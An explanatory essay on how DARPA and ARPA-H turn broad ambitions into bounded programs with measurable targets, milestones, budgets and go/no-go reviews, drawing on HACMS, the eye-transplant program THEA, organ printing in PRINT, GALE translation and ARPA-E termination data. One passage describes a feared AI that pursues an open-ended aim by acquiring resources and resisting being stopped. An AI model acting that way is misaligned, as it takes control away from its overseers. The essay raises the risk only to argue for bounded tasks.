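# DARPA and ARPA-H Programs: Can Ambitious Research Be Run as Bounded Work?

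## What are DARPA and ARPA-H, and what does it mean to bound research?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for research that is likely to fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is a much younger agency that applies the same approach to medicine. Both have aims so broad that nobody could say when the work would be finished, but they pursue them through programs that last a few years. Each program has a stated target and a budget, and officials can end it early.

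### Two agencies, sixty-four years apart

The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957. On 7 February 1958 the US Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, issued the directive that created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, to prevent another such surprise. The agency became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name. Part of the argument for a separate agency was that rivalry between the military services had let the Soviets reach space first, according to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018). ARPA began with space, missile defence and solid rocket fuel. By 1960 the new civilian space agency, NASA, was operating, and ARPA turned to risky military technology that private companies were not supporting.

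DARPA's stated mission today is to "create and prevent technological surprise". Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. DARPA receives a small share of the Defense Department's money for research, development and testing, 3.3% in 2021 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In its financial report for fiscal year 2024, DARPA (2024) reported about 250 government employees, nearly 100 of them program managers, who together oversaw about 300 projects. That count excludes the contractors who give the managers technical and administrative help.

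ARPA-H grew out of several years of calls for a health agency modeled on DARPA. The Biden administration proposed it in the budget request for fiscal year 2022 and asked for $6.5 billion. Congress gave it $1 billion on 15 March 2022, which ARPA-H's *Our Story* treats as the agency's founding date. A December 2022 law then made it permanent. The U.S. Code's section *Advanced Research Projects Agency–Health* places it within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and limits it to eight program offices. Its job is to advance health research that "cannot be readily accomplished through traditional research or commercial activity", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023). In practice that often means work that has outgrown the university laboratory but is still too uncertain for a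 company to take on.

Congress has given ARPA-H $1.5 billion a year since fiscal year 2023. The President has requested $945 million for 2027, a 37% cut. He requested the same amount for 2026, but Congress kept the budget at $1.5 billion. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees*, which sets out the 2027 request, also shows that the agency is still filling its posts. It has the equivalent of 132 full-time staff. In fiscal year 2025 it had 27 program managers against a target of 50, and it committed 6.9% of its discretionary money within the first year, against a target of 60%.

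Both agencies pay other people to do research instead of running their own laboratories. This makes it much easier to leave a field, because they have no building to keep open and no permanent scientific staff to find work for. Windham (2019), in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, credits this arrangement, along with the short programs, for DARPA's ability to change subject as new problems come up. Three sister agencies also use the ARPA name: HSARPA for homeland security, IARPA for the intelligence services and ARPA-E for energy.

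### Who does what

Most programs begin with a program manager, a scientist or engineer who comes from a university, a company or another part of government and stays for a few years. The manager proposes a program, persuades the agency's leaders to fund it, chooses the teams and follows their work closely. ARPA-H will not hire a candidate who has no idea for a program.

In *Serving as a DARPA PM*, Kathleen Fisher (2021) describes her time as a program manager. She came to DARPA from Tufts University in 2011 and devised HACMS, a program on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what software can and cannot do. Most people thought these methods worked only on toy problems. Fisher wanted to show that they could produce practical software that was very hard to hack.

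A manager with such an idea gets thirty minutes to present it to the heads of DARPA's offices and the agency's leadership, and thirty more to answer questions. Many prepare by working through the Heilmeier questions, a checklist written by a DARPA director in the 1970s. Once a program is funded, the manager writes a public call for proposals and chooses among the replies with help from a committee of government experts. DARPA backed HACMS with $80 million over four and a half years. Fisher ran the program for the first half and left in 2014. In the culminating test in 2017, professional hackers attacked a Boeing helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board. The hackers knew the system well and started with full access to one section of the helicopter's mission-control computer, but they could not break out of that section to disrupt the flight.

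The director oversees the program managers and, with a deputy, approves every new program, reviews the running ones and tries to keep a sensible balance among them. DARPA also has office directors between the director and the program managers, so a new program needs approval at two levels, which is very few for a government agency. At the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research in US universities, managers generally inherit their programs and select projects mainly by how a panel of outside scientists ranks them. A DARPA manager may consult such a panel but doesn't have to.

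"Performer" is the agencies' word for an outside team that does the research, such as a university group, a large company, a start-up, a hospital or a government laboratory. ARPA-H says that "Program Managers set the destination; performers chart the route." A performer therefore has a good deal of freedom to choose its methods but very little say over the goal.

A program has one goal, one manager at a time, a budget and an end date, while a project is the work of a single funded team within a program. ARPA-H's first program, NITRO, began in May 2023 with the goal of getting joints damaged by osteoarthritis to heal themselves. In March 2024, the agency picked five teams across three technical areas, so NITRO was one program with several projects.

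Windham gives two reasons for paying several teams at once. Sometimes nobody knows which technical approach will work, so the manager backs a few to find out. In other cases the goal needs several parts, such as hardware from one team and software from another. A manager can drop one of several competing approaches and lose little, but if a team building a necessary part fails, the whole program may fail. Some programs consist of a single large project, such as a prototype aircraft. ARPA-H also funds some projects outside any program, through an open call for ideas.

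### Five limits

Bounded work is limited in five ways. Its goal is specific enough that people can tell when it is finished. It ends on a set date, finished or not. Its budget is capped. Its rules define what the workers may do on their own and what needs someone else's permission. Someone outside the work can stop it, whether or not the workers agree.

A job can have some of these and lack others. Suppose a couple hire a builder by the hour to cure a damp wall. The goal is clear, the builder must ask before touching the neighbour's side, and the couple can send him home at any time. But nobody has agreed on a date or a price, so the job could run on for months. Now suppose they fix a price and a date, but pay the whole sum in advance. Time and money are now limited, but if the couple tell the builder to leave, he will keep the money, so their power to stop him is worth much less.

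An ARPA program, at least on paper, has all five. A test can show whether its goal has been met. One ARPA-H project, HEART, aims to print a working human heart in under an hour. So far the team has printed a full-sized heart structure in four hours. The structure recreates the organ's anatomy but does not yet beat. Anyone can compare that result with the goal and see roughly how far the team has to go, which would be impossible if the goal were "better treatment for heart disease".

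A typical DARPA program has a time limit of three to five years. The research can continue after that, because a program with promising results can have a successor, and Windham notes that DARPA has pursued some technologies through several generations of programs. But the team's claim to more money ends with the program, so somebody has to propose the research again and win approval.

As with the builder, the power to stop work is tied to payment. ARPA-H pays performers only as they reach agreed milestones, so officials can end a project by withholding the next payment. At DARPA, the program manager has the largest say in ending a project, though the office director and the agency's director must agree. At both agencies, the people who decide are not the people whose research is at stake. Alicia Jackson, ARPA-H's director, told Congress in her letter introducing the 2027 budget request that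 when projects miss their milestones "we end them quickly". However, she was asking for funding, and the letter gives no count of the projects ARPA-H has ended.

The limit on authority is the easiest to overlook. DARPA pays for prototypes that prove a concept, not for the finished systems that soldiers use. Even when a prototype performs well, its makers cannot put it into service. The armed forces, another agency or a company makes that decision, and each has its own budget and its own reasons to say no. Likewise, a performer at ARPA-H whose experiment succeeds cannot sell the treatment until regulators approve it.

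These limits have been tighter at some times than at others. In the 1960s, ARPA's managers had looser funding and could carry unspent money from one year into the next. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, made much more use of milestones that a team had to meet for its project to continue. A director can tighten or relax the five limits, and they can change a good deal while the agency keeps its name and reputation.

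### Aims that never finish

An open-ended aim has no point at which it counts as finished, so more effort always seems worthwhile. DARPA's aim of preventing technological surprise is open-ended because a rival may always be working on another surprise, and no test could show that the danger had passed. ARPA-H's mission, to "accelerate better health outcomes for all Americans", has no end point either. An agency with an open-ended aim tends to continue even after it loses much of its original work. DARPA lost a large part of its original purpose when NASA took over the space work, but it found other work and is now in its seventh decade.

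An aim can lack the first of the five limits, as an open-ended one does, and still meet the other four. Congress sets DARPA's budget each year, and the Defense Department has authority over the agency. But the missing limit makes the others harder to enforce, because there is always a respectable argument for one more year and a larger budget. The agencies deal with this by leaving the open-ended aim to the director and Congress and handing out only finite pieces of it. Fisher's performers were hired to make software that a skilled team could not break into, not to prevent technological surprise. Once the helicopter had passed its test, nothing in that job justified another $80 million.

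This division of labour matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers fear that a capable AI system pursuing an open-ended aim would gain reasons to acquire resources and resist being stopped, even if nobody built in greed or a fear of death. When an aim is never finished, more money and computing power nearly always help, and a system that is switched off can make no further progress. This reasoning is weaker for a task with an end, because extra resources add little past a certain point, but a system might still want more than its share to meet a deadline or make sure that it had succeeded. People who want AI to cure diseases or make scientific discoveries sometimes assume that this requires a system that has the whole ambition as its own goal. If DARPA and ARPA-H get comparable results from teams that each pursue only a small, finite part of an ambition, that is evidence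 against the assumption, and there is less reason to build the kind of system that these researchers fear.

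## How is a broad ambition turned into a measurable target?

Calvin Roberts spent his career as an eye surgeon, mostly transplanting corneas, the clear front layer of the eye. Patients used to ask him why he didn't give them a whole new eye, and he explained that nobody knew how to reconnect the nerves. He joined ARPA-H to run a program that aims to find out how, as he said in Federal News Network's *This agency hopes to achieve the miraculous* (2024).

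That program is THEA, short for Transplantation of Human Eye Allografts (an allograft is tissue from another person). ARPA-H's web page of the same name has the heading "What if we could cure blindness?" The program's target is narrower, a transplanted eye that sees. The three leading causes of blindness in the United States, which are glaucoma, macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy, all damage the retina or the optic nerve, and current treatments only slow the loss. A working transplant would replace the damaged parts whichever disease was the cause, so this target covers much of the ambition. It would not help a person blinded by a stroke in the visual part of the brain.

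### From a pitch to a program

Candidates for program manager at ARPA-H start narrowing the ambition before they are hired. According to ARPA-H's *Program Manager Application*, they submit a three-page program concept and up to five other one-paragraph ideas, because the agency expects a manager to launch a new program every year or year and a half. A technical lead works through a couple of drafts with promising candidates, who then present the idea to the staff and meet the leadership. New programs therefore depend on hiring. ARPA-H stopped reviewing applications under a White House order of July 2025, and during such a freeze its new programs have to come from the managers it already has.

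The three-page concept has to answer ten questions. Eight come from George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. ARPA-H added the last two and widened the question about risk. Each question is paraphrased below, with the limits from the previous section that it helps to set.

| Question | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1. What are you trying to do, in plain words, and which health problem would it solve? | Goal |
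| 2. How do people deal with the problem now, and where do their methods fall short? | None directly, though it gives a baseline for the goal |
| 3. What is new about your approach, and why could it work now? | None |
| 4. Who would benefit, and how much difference would success make? | None |
| 5. What might prevent success? (ARPA-H's addition: what risks does the program itself create?) | Authority, in part |
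| 6. How long will it take? | Time |
| 7. How much will it cost? | Money |
| 8. Which tests will show progress midway and success at the end? | Goal, and the power to stop |
| 9. (ARPA-H) How will you allow for cost, access and ease of use, so that the result reaches everyone? | Goal |
| 10. (ARPA-H) How might people misunderstand or misuse the program, and how can you prevent that? | Authority, in part |

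Good answers to the listed questions fix the goal, the time and the money. They only partly settle the power to stop the work, because a midway test gives officials an occasion and a reason to end it but does not establish who decides. The questions cover authority least. A manager who foresees misuse may write restrictions into the program, but none of the questions covers what performers may do without asking permission. Most of those rules come from contracts, regulators and ethics boards.

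Few managers could answer all this alone, so at DARPA they ask military liaisons what the armed forces need. They then bring scientists together, sometimes flying a group out, to work out what might meet that need. If an idea needs a first result before anyone will back a whole program, managers can pay for small exploratory studies, known as seedlings. At ARPA-E, the energy agency, program directors hold similar gatherings and then pitch a program to the leadership, who either accept it or ask the director to explore further. Azoulay and colleagues found that this process could take up to 18 months of a three-year contract, so a director typically creates just one program.

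The researchers at these workshops often go on to compete for the money, which gives them a reason to steer the target towards what they can already do. They may also hold back their best ideas if they don't trust the official to keep those ideas from rivals. Azoulay and colleagues note that an ARPA-style agency can lose this trust.

After the director approves a program, ARPA-H notifies Congress before launching it. In fiscal year 2025, that notice came 39 days after approval by the agency's Science and Technology Board, while ARPA-H aims for 30. The manager can then publish a call for proposals, which the agency calls a solicitation.

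### Dividing up the eye

ARPA-H issued the final call for THEA on 16 February 2024 and gave teams until 25 April to submit full proposals, according to its official notice, *Transplantation of Human Eye Allografts (THEA)* (2024). The call split the work into three technical areas, and failure in any of them would leave the patient blind. The first is retrieving donor eyes and keeping them alive until surgery, because an eye survives for only minutes without a blood supply. Roberts said this could mean keeping them alive for as long as 24 hours. The second is reconnecting the optic nerve. The third is the operation and its aftermath, which covers joining muscles and blood vessels, preventing rejection, and testing whether the eye works.

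In an application reproduced in the University of Kentucky's *Total Human Eye-allotransplantation Innovation Advancement (THEIA)*, a team led by the University of Colorado cited a THEA program target of preserving eyes for 48 hours, with more than 24 hours of storage needed in the first phase. The team proposed its own targets for the harder parts. At least 90% of the retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve, were to survive in the donor eye. In rats, pigs and monkeys, these fibres were to restore at least half the normal connections to the brain's visual centres. The treated eye was to regain at least 10% of the function of a healthy one.

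That last figure, 10% of normal vision, falls far short of the ambition to "cure blindness". Measured by sharpness alone, it would be about 20/200, which still counts as legally blind in the United States. But it would be a large gain for someone who sees nothing, and the team also planned to measure colour, contrast and field of vision.

The Colorado team asked for $166.7 million over six years. On 2 December 2024, ARPA-H committed up to $125 million to the entire program, according to the National Eye Institute's *ARPA-H announces funding for development of eye transplantation* (2024). Roberts said that under the first four awards, Colorado and Stanford would work on all three areas, the Bascom Palmer Eye Institute in Miami on retrieval and preservation, and a company called InGel on scaffolds that guide growing nerves. Three teams would therefore work on repairing the nerve, so two could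 continue if one team's approach failed.

### Numbers that a team can fail

PRINT, ARPA-H's program for printing organs, shows how detailed a target can become. Teams had to propose a way to print a kidney, a heart or a liver that the patient's body would accept without anti-rejection drugs. The call, ARPA-H's *Personalized Regenerative Immunocompetent Nanotechnology Tissue (PRINT)* (2024), allows five years. The first phase lasts 36 months and ends with tests in small animals, and the second lasts 24 months and ends with tests in pigs. A team that chose the heart faced these tests, among others:

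| By the end of | What the team must show |
|---|---|
| Month 6 | A source of cells that costs at most $5,000 per billion, with more than 85% alive after storage |
| Month 9 | More than 90% purity for each type of heart cell |
| Month 24 | A printed heart that works outside the body, beating 60 to 120 times a minute, pumping 3 to 6 litres a minute and ejecting 50–70% of the blood in its chamber with each beat |
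| Month 36 | Implants in more than ten small animals, which survive three to six months without rejection or tumours |
| Month 60 | Implants in more than five large animals, with similar survival and normal heart function |

ARPA-H wrote that it set these goals "with the intention of bounding the scope of effort" while leaving teams as free as possible in how they reached them. A team that finds a metric meaningless for its approach must propose another and show how much the approach improves on existing technology. Government laboratories, not the teams, oversee the evaluation at the end of the first phase. The call also sets a limit on authority that Heilmeier's list does not, barring any money for research on human subjects until every approval is in place.

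But some of the targets are inconsistent. The summary of the call describes an organ that restores at least 40% of normal function in a large animal, whereas the milestones require normal function, so a pig with a half-strength kidney would meet only the first standard. The cost figures are also hard to reconcile. In the second phase a team may spend up to $50,000 per billion cells, and an organ takes ten billion, so the cells alone could cost $500,000. Yet the ideal price for a finished kidney is under $200,000. ARPA-H may have expected costs to fall as production grew, but it did not make that a milestone.

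### Choosing teams without a ranking

ARPA-H published the PRINT call on 9 April 2024 and asked each team for a five-page summary by 28 May. Invited teams then had until 8 July to submit a full proposal of up to thirty pages, plus a budget. Reviewers judged each proposal by four criteria, in descending order of importance: scientific and technical merit, the team's abilities, the contribution to ARPA-H's mission, and whether the costs were realistic. They did not compare proposals with one another, because the teams were not all proposing the same work. The agency put cost last because, it said, teams that compete on price tend to offer safe ideas and staff them with junior people.

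When a funder ranks proposals by outside experts' average scores, a proposal that divides the experts will usually lose to one they all find acceptable. Azoulay and colleagues point to evidence that reviewers are also biased against novelty, which is a problem for an agency meant to fund novel work. DARPA's managers can avoid this problem by doing without such a panel. ARPA-E's managers read the reviews but often depart from the ranking, and a study has since examined this practice. This freedom also lets managers choose teams for how well they fit together.

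The DARPA model leaves managers plenty of room for personal taste. For the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, the manager Robert Taylor passed over the large contractor Raytheon for a group of smaller teams that he considered a better "cultural fit". The network was built, but a manager with poor judgement would have had the same freedom. Azoulay and colleagues accept this as a drawback of the model, because giving managers more discretion makes the results depend more on who they are.

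### What makes a target usable

A target should be hard but not known to be impossible. The review *Visual Neurorestoration* describes a patient with severe burns who received a transplant of a whole human eye and part of a face. A year later the eye was still alive, but the patient could not see with it. THEA's target is therefore roughly right, because the surgery can work and the missing step is reconnecting the nerve. Roberts is optimistic about that step because everyone's eyes send the brain the same kind of signal, so a recipient's brain should be able to interpret signals from a donor's eye once the two are connected. That sounds reasonable, but it can't be tested until a nerve has been reconnected. A target should also not be too easy, and PRINT's call excludes simple tissue grafts that would improve an organ only slightly.

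Someone outside the team must also be able to check the result. THEA's final exam is easy to check because an independent doctor can test whether a formerly blind person sees. The midway exams are much harder. Sight would take months to return, and in the meantime an official cannot easily tell a nerve that is growing slowly from one that has stopped. Roberts said in 2024 that the teams would have to develop new ways to watch the healing at the level of cells. ARPA-H was still looking for better methods of imaging the optic nerve in 2026, when its *Sources Sought* invited companies to describe them. Without such methods, officials could cancel a treatment that was about to work or keep paying for one that never will.

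In its April 2026 budget request, ARPA-H credited THEA's teams with several firsts. They had retrieved, transported and preserved viable whole eyes from human donors, grown key nerve cells past the optic chiasm, where the two optic nerves meet behind the eyes, and regrown a severed optic nerve with an electrical field. The request does not name the species for the nerve results, but in the notice about imaging ARPA-H described regrowing these cells towards the brain's visual centres in rats, and still called nerve repair the largest technical challenge. Casey reports in *Can a Severed Optic Nerve Regrow?* that the Colorado-led team has since moved into the program's second phase. The nerve results are real advances on the hardest part of the problem, but the request does not list an animal that sees through a transplanted eye, and Roberts has said that he would not consider human patients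 until a large animal had regained its sight.

Finally, a good target leaves the method open. In 2010, ARPA-E started GRIDS, a program on storing electricity for the grid, and required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below prices at the time. Teams could use a new battery chemistry or something other than a battery. The industry later adopted the figure as its own benchmark. PRINT allows nearly as much freedom in the form of an organ. A team may print a whole organ, part of one, or a substitute that sits elsewhere in the body, as long as it does the organ's work.

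But PRINT's teams do have to print, and THEA's have to transplant, so each target already commits its program to one method that may not work. Other researchers hope to restore sight by replacing damaged cells or genes without replacing the eye. If whole-eye transplants prove unworkable, a THEA performer cannot simply switch to one of those approaches, and ARPA-H would have to start another program. Roberts's choice of target reduces the risk a little, because a treatment that regrows the optic nerve might also help people who keep their own eyes, and perhaps people with spinal injuries.

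### Which problems suit the model

Some ambitions are easier to divide this way than others. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits a problem under three conditions. The mission must be practical and have measurable goals. The technology must be young, with a lot of room to improve. And something must be keeping private companies from developing it on their own.

The condition that a technology be young is based on the S-curve, a common pattern that appears when a technology's performance is plotted against the total effort put into it. The curve is nearly flat at first, while researchers work out the basics. It then climbs steeply as each extra year of work brings large gains, and flattens again as the technology nears its limits. Azoulay and colleagues place the ARPA model near the start of the curve, where an idea exists but few people have worked on it. A few years of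 concentrated funding can show whether the steep part is within reach. Late in the curve, the same money would buy only small improvements, which a company that sells the product has good reason to pay for itself.

These conditions exclude much research. High-energy physics fails the first because physicists do it to understand nature, not to develop a product. Routine improvement of an existing product fails the second. Ordinary drug development may fail the third. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues used pharmaceuticals as their example of an industry without the problem, because a start-up takes a drug through early trials and a larger firm then buys it and continues the work. Four years later, Congress created ARPA-H, an ARPA for medicine. Creating it was consistent with that view as long as ARPA-H sticks to projects that don't follow this path, as its founding law requires. A slightly better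 eye drop would not qualify, but a whole-eye transplant easily does, since it needs surgeons, organ banks and nerve biologists as well as drugs, and no company has a business in it.

The first condition seems to exclude too much. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH effort with the goal of "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain", because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. DARPA's own mission is just as hard to measure, but the agency divides it into smaller pieces that can be measured.

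The ambition to understand the brain could also be divided into measurable targets. ARPA-H's plans for 2027 include work on identifying and visualizing neural circuits in real time, and an outsider could certainly check whether such a tool works. It is harder to tell whether meeting such targets would add up to understanding the brain. A blind woman who can see with a transplanted eye has been cured of blindness, and nobody needs a theory to connect that target to the ambition. But scientists may have a tool that displays every active circuit in a brain and still understand that brain no better than before. A manager could try to test understanding more directly, for example by asking teams to predict a mouse's next movement from the activity of its neurons, but a statistical model might pass that test without anyone learning why the mouse moved.

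So the objection of Azoulay and colleagues applies to understanding as a goal, but not to building the instruments scientists need to pursue it. An ARPA program could build a better brain scanner in five years. To find out what the scans mean, scientists would still need longer grants and the freedom to change their research question. Azoulay and colleagues want governments to keep funding that kind of research alongside the ARPA agencies.

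## What happens at a go/no-go decision, and how often does it stop anything?

At a go/no-go decision, officials can continue a project, shrink it, extend it, redirect it or stop it. For example, a team printing a heart for ARPA-H must show by month 9 that each type of heart cell is more than 90% pure. If it reached only 85%, officials could end the project, allow three more months, lower the target, trim the budget or pay another laboratory to supply the cells. At ARPA-E, which has the best published data, officials rarely stop a project.

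### From one phase to the next

Officials commit money to a program one phase at a time. ARPA-H pays PRINT's teams to test organs in small animals before it pays for tests in pigs, so a team whose kidneys fail in the first phase should never receive money for the second. At DARPA, a later phase can be an option in the original contract. BBN Technologies, a research company in Massachusetts, carried out the third phase of a translation program under such an option, according to Makhoul's *AGILE* (2010), its final report on that phase. Officials who dislike the results can decline to buy the next phase without having to cancel anything.

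Program managers and performers stay in touch between reviews. DARPA (2025) tells prospective contractors to expect milestones, reports, technical meetings and regular contact with the program manager. In *Program Management at DARPA*, Jackel (2019) recalls running robotics programs under Tony Tether, the director who made more use of go/no-go milestones. Jackel reported to the agency's leaders about once a year and otherwise had almost full control. He writes that programs rarely went as their managers expected, so managers had to keep changing them. He also helped plan the field tests and spent much of his time in the mountains or the desert watching robots.

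Jackel's predecessor warned him that people who depend on a manager for money will treat him like a king. Jackel adds that nobody contradicts a program manager, who can easily come to overestimate his own intellect. A team that won't contradict its manager may not volunteer bad news either, which is a good reason to have outsiders oversee the test, as they do at the end of PRINT's first phase.

The form of payment determines how much a failed test costs the agency. Usually, the government covers all or part of a team's costs as they arise, whether or not the research is going well. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group that favours payment for results, argues that cost sharing invites overruns because a project that takes longer can collect more federal money. Milestone payments remove that incentive. If a team is due $1 million for each of five results and achieves only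 two, the agency pays $2 million and the team bears any further costs.

The drawback is that somebody has to finance the work between payments. A large company can do this easily, but a university laboratory or a start-up may not. An agency can help by paying some money early, but then it loses some leverage over the team.

Agencies often use an Other Transaction agreement for this purpose. This flexible contract falls outside the government's ordinary procurement and grant rules, so the two sides can agree on milestones and a payment for each. When ARPA-H uses these agreements, the U.S. Code requires it to hold a competition where practicable. For each project, the program manager must also explain to the director why the agreement is essential to success, get approval, and report on the work every year.

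When several teams are pursuing the same goal, a review can also reduce the number of teams, which DARPA calls downselecting. The agency tries many approaches while they are cheap and drops the weakest before the expensive phase. A team that has made respectable progress can therefore lose its funding because another team has made more.

### Who recommends and who decides

At ARPA-E and ARPA-H, as at DARPA, the manager makes a recommendation to someone more senior, who decides. ARPA-E's managers, called program directors, recommend which projects to fund, redirect or end, but only the agency's director can make funding decisions.

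Congress wrote ARPA-H's review procedure into law. The program manager must review each project's progress towards its milestones within 18 months of the award, and before the agency pays out more money. The manager can then recommend that the director expand, restructure or terminate the project. The director must "restructure, expand, or terminate" any project or program that is not achieving its goals.

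The law sets no pass mark, and it lets the director expand a failing project. That can be sensible if the team is failing for lack of money, but it means the law guarantees a review, not that any project will stop. The 18-month deadline may also come before a project's key results are due. PRINT's heart teams, for example, do not have to show a beating heart until month 24. At 18 months an official could check whether a team had cheap, pure heart cells, but would know little about whether the team could build a heart from them.

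In its 2027 budget request, ARPA-H describes its program managers as making "decisive go/no-go milestone decisions", but the law gives them only the power to recommend. The difference may matter little in practice, because the director oversees more than two dozen programs and hundreds of performers and will usually have to rely on the managers' advice. But a manager who devised a program and picked its teams has reasons to be hopeful about them. The director has less at stake in any one project but also knows less about it.

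### A translation program with a pass mark

GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) was a DARPA program to build software that would translate Arabic and Chinese into English and extract the facts military users needed. It began in 2005 and could run for up to five years. DARPA hired three teams, led by BBN, IBM and the non-profit institute SRI International, each with university partners. DARPA would test the teams every year and could then drop the worst one or end the whole program, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*. John Makhoul, who led BBN's team, called being dropped "unthinkable".

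In *Language Research at DARPA*, program manager Olive (2006) put the accuracy of existing systems at 55% for text and 35% for speech. His targets were 75% for text and 65% for speech after one year, and 95% after five years. The extraction software had a separate first-year target of half of what a human could do.

To measure accuracy, human editors made the fewest edits needed to give each machine translation the same meaning as a careful human translation. The error rate was the number of edits divided by the number of words, and accuracy was 100% minus the error rate. In one example from Olive, a sentence about an assassination in the Iraqi city of Baquba, the machine had translated the city's name as "the city of penalty". The sentence needed 11 edits in 33 words, for an accuracy of 67%, which would have met the target for speech but not the one for text.

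The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, describes its work on the evaluation in *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE*. The teams still ran the test on their own premises. They received the recordings and documents in June 2006 and sent back their translations on what The Spokesman-Review calls the honour system.

The results depended heavily on the editors. *Rosetta* (Roukos, 2006), a presentation on the IBM team's work, compared two sets of edits to the same translations of 18 Arabic news articles. Editors at the Linguistic Data Consortium, who supplied the scores for the evaluation, found error rates of 19% to 21% for the three teams. IBM's editors found 33% to 34%. The target allowed 25%, so all three teams would have passed with the consortium's editors and failed with IBM's. The consortium put each passage through several rounds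 of editing and kept the lowest error rate, which probably explains much of the gap.

Whether IBM passed also depended on how DARPA combined the scores. IBM's translations of news broadcasts were 71% accurate for Arabic and 68% for Chinese, above the 65% target for speech. Its translations of broadcast conversations, where people speak less carefully, scored 64% and 63%. If the two kinds of broadcast counted equally, IBM passed in both languages, though in Chinese by only a quarter of a percentage point. If each kind had to meet the target separately, IBM failed in both languages.

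DARPA took three months to announce its decision, and all three teams started the second year's work in the meantime. Tether and Olive decided that every team had made enough progress to continue, but they made the later tests stricter. By the third year, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*, teams had to reach 80% accuracy on 80% of the spoken Chinese and 85% accuracy on 85% of the spoken Arabic, so a few excellent translations could no longer make up for many bad ones.

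BBN's team met all four of its Arabic translation targets in that phase but only one of four in Chinese, though Makhoul reports that it came close on the other three. These were the best results of any team. BBN examined the documents that had failed, listed the most common causes of error, and planned to put special effort into Chinese in phase 4. Defense Industry Daily reported that DARPA also extended IBM's contract into phase 4, with an option for phase 5, although IBM's results were no better than BBN's.

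That was a reasonable way to treat a near miss. Human translators also made more errors in Chinese than in Arabic, so the target may have been harder than DARPA realised. But a team could miss three of its four Chinese targets and continue, so the targets were not ordinary pass marks. Missing them gave DARPA grounds to stop a team, which gave the teams a strong reason to worry, but officials used their judgement in deciding whether to do so.

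The threat of cancellation can be useful even if officials seldom carry it out. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) models a contractor who can hide slack work by inventing setbacks or delaying reports of real ones. A sponsor that always grants more time rewards false claims, while one that always cancels loses projects worth finishing. In the paper's solution, the sponsor sets a soft deadline, pays a bonus for early delivery, and responds to a late setback by choosing at random between the shortest workable extension and cancellation. Some of these cancellations waste good work, but the risk of one gives the contractor a reason to report honestly. A real agency is unlikely to cancel projects at random, but if it threatens teams every year and never drops any, they will eventually stop taking the threat seriously.

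### What an unreliable gate costs

A test can pass an approach that will never work or stop one that would have worked. Suppose ten teams are each trying a different approach, and only one of the approaches can work, but nobody knows which. Each team costs $5 million in phase one and $30 million in phase two.

If the agency funds all ten approaches to the end, it pays $50 million for phase one and $300 million for phase two, or $350 million in total. A perfect gate between the phases would pass only the viable approach, so the total would be $80 million. Now suppose the gate has a 20% chance of stopping the viable approach and a 20% chance of passing each of the nine others. An average of 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 approaches then enter phase two, and the average total cost is $50 million plus 2.6 times $30 million, or $128 million.

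| Rule | Average cost | Chance that the viable approach survives |
|---|---|---|
| Fund all ten to the end | $350m | 100% |
| Perfect gate | $80m | 100% |
| Gate that errs 20% of the time in each direction | $128m | 80% |
| The same gate, with a second test for approaches that fail | $176m, plus the extra tests | 96% |

The unreliable gate saves $222 million compared with funding everyone, but one time in five it stops the only approach that works. If a working approach is worth more than $1.11 billion, a 20% chance of losing it costs more than the gate saves, and the agency would do better on average without a gate. A way to restore sight could easily be worth more than that. Wrongly stopping an approach therefore does the most damage in the ambitious programs that ARPA agencies favour.

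An agency could reduce this risk by retesting every approach that fails. If the two tests err independently, the viable approach survives 96% of the time and the average cost rises to $176 million. GALE held a "retest evaluation" in January 2008, and *Development of SRI's translation systems for broadcast news and broadcast conversations* (Zheng, Wang and Ayan, 2008) describes the new systems SRI's researchers built for it. But a second test helps much less if it has the same flaw as the first. In THEA, for instance, a slowly growing optic nerve could look dead both times.

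The example also assumes that the agency knows how often its go/no-go decisions are wrong. An agency can eventually find out which of the approaches it passed turned out badly, but it seldom learns how the ones it stopped would have turned out, because they lost their funding. A cautious official could therefore stop good projects for years without seeing evidence of the mistake.

### How often ARPA-E ends a project early

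The most detailed evidence on these decisions comes from Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, who analysed ARPA-E's internal records. Many of their figures appear in the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), for which they were consultants. The agency had started 471 projects by the end of 2015, with an average award of $2.3 million. Most lasted two to three years.

ARPA-E reviews every project each quarter. The program director rates it green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major go/no-go milestones and may not recover. Of all quarterly ratings, 55% were green, 38% yellow and 7% red, so projects were behind on their milestones nearly half the time. Only 9% of projects were green in every review, and 39% were red at least once.

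After a bad quarter, the program director tries to find out what the team has learned. If a milestone was too ambitious, the director and the team may lower, postpone or delete it. If a team meets its milestones easily, later ones may become harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the true share with changes is higher, because staff did not always record a new date or figure for an existing milestone.

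On average, the reviews also increased a project's budget by $0.2 million, or about 9% of the average award, and extended its timeline by half a year. If officials used reviews mainly to save money on failing research, one would expect budgets to shrink.

The National Academies say that ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or 5.7%, but also that only 234 projects had finished by the end of 2015. If the 440 includes projects that were still running, the share of finished projects that ended early was 10.7%. Either way, at least 89% of finished projects ran to the end of their term.

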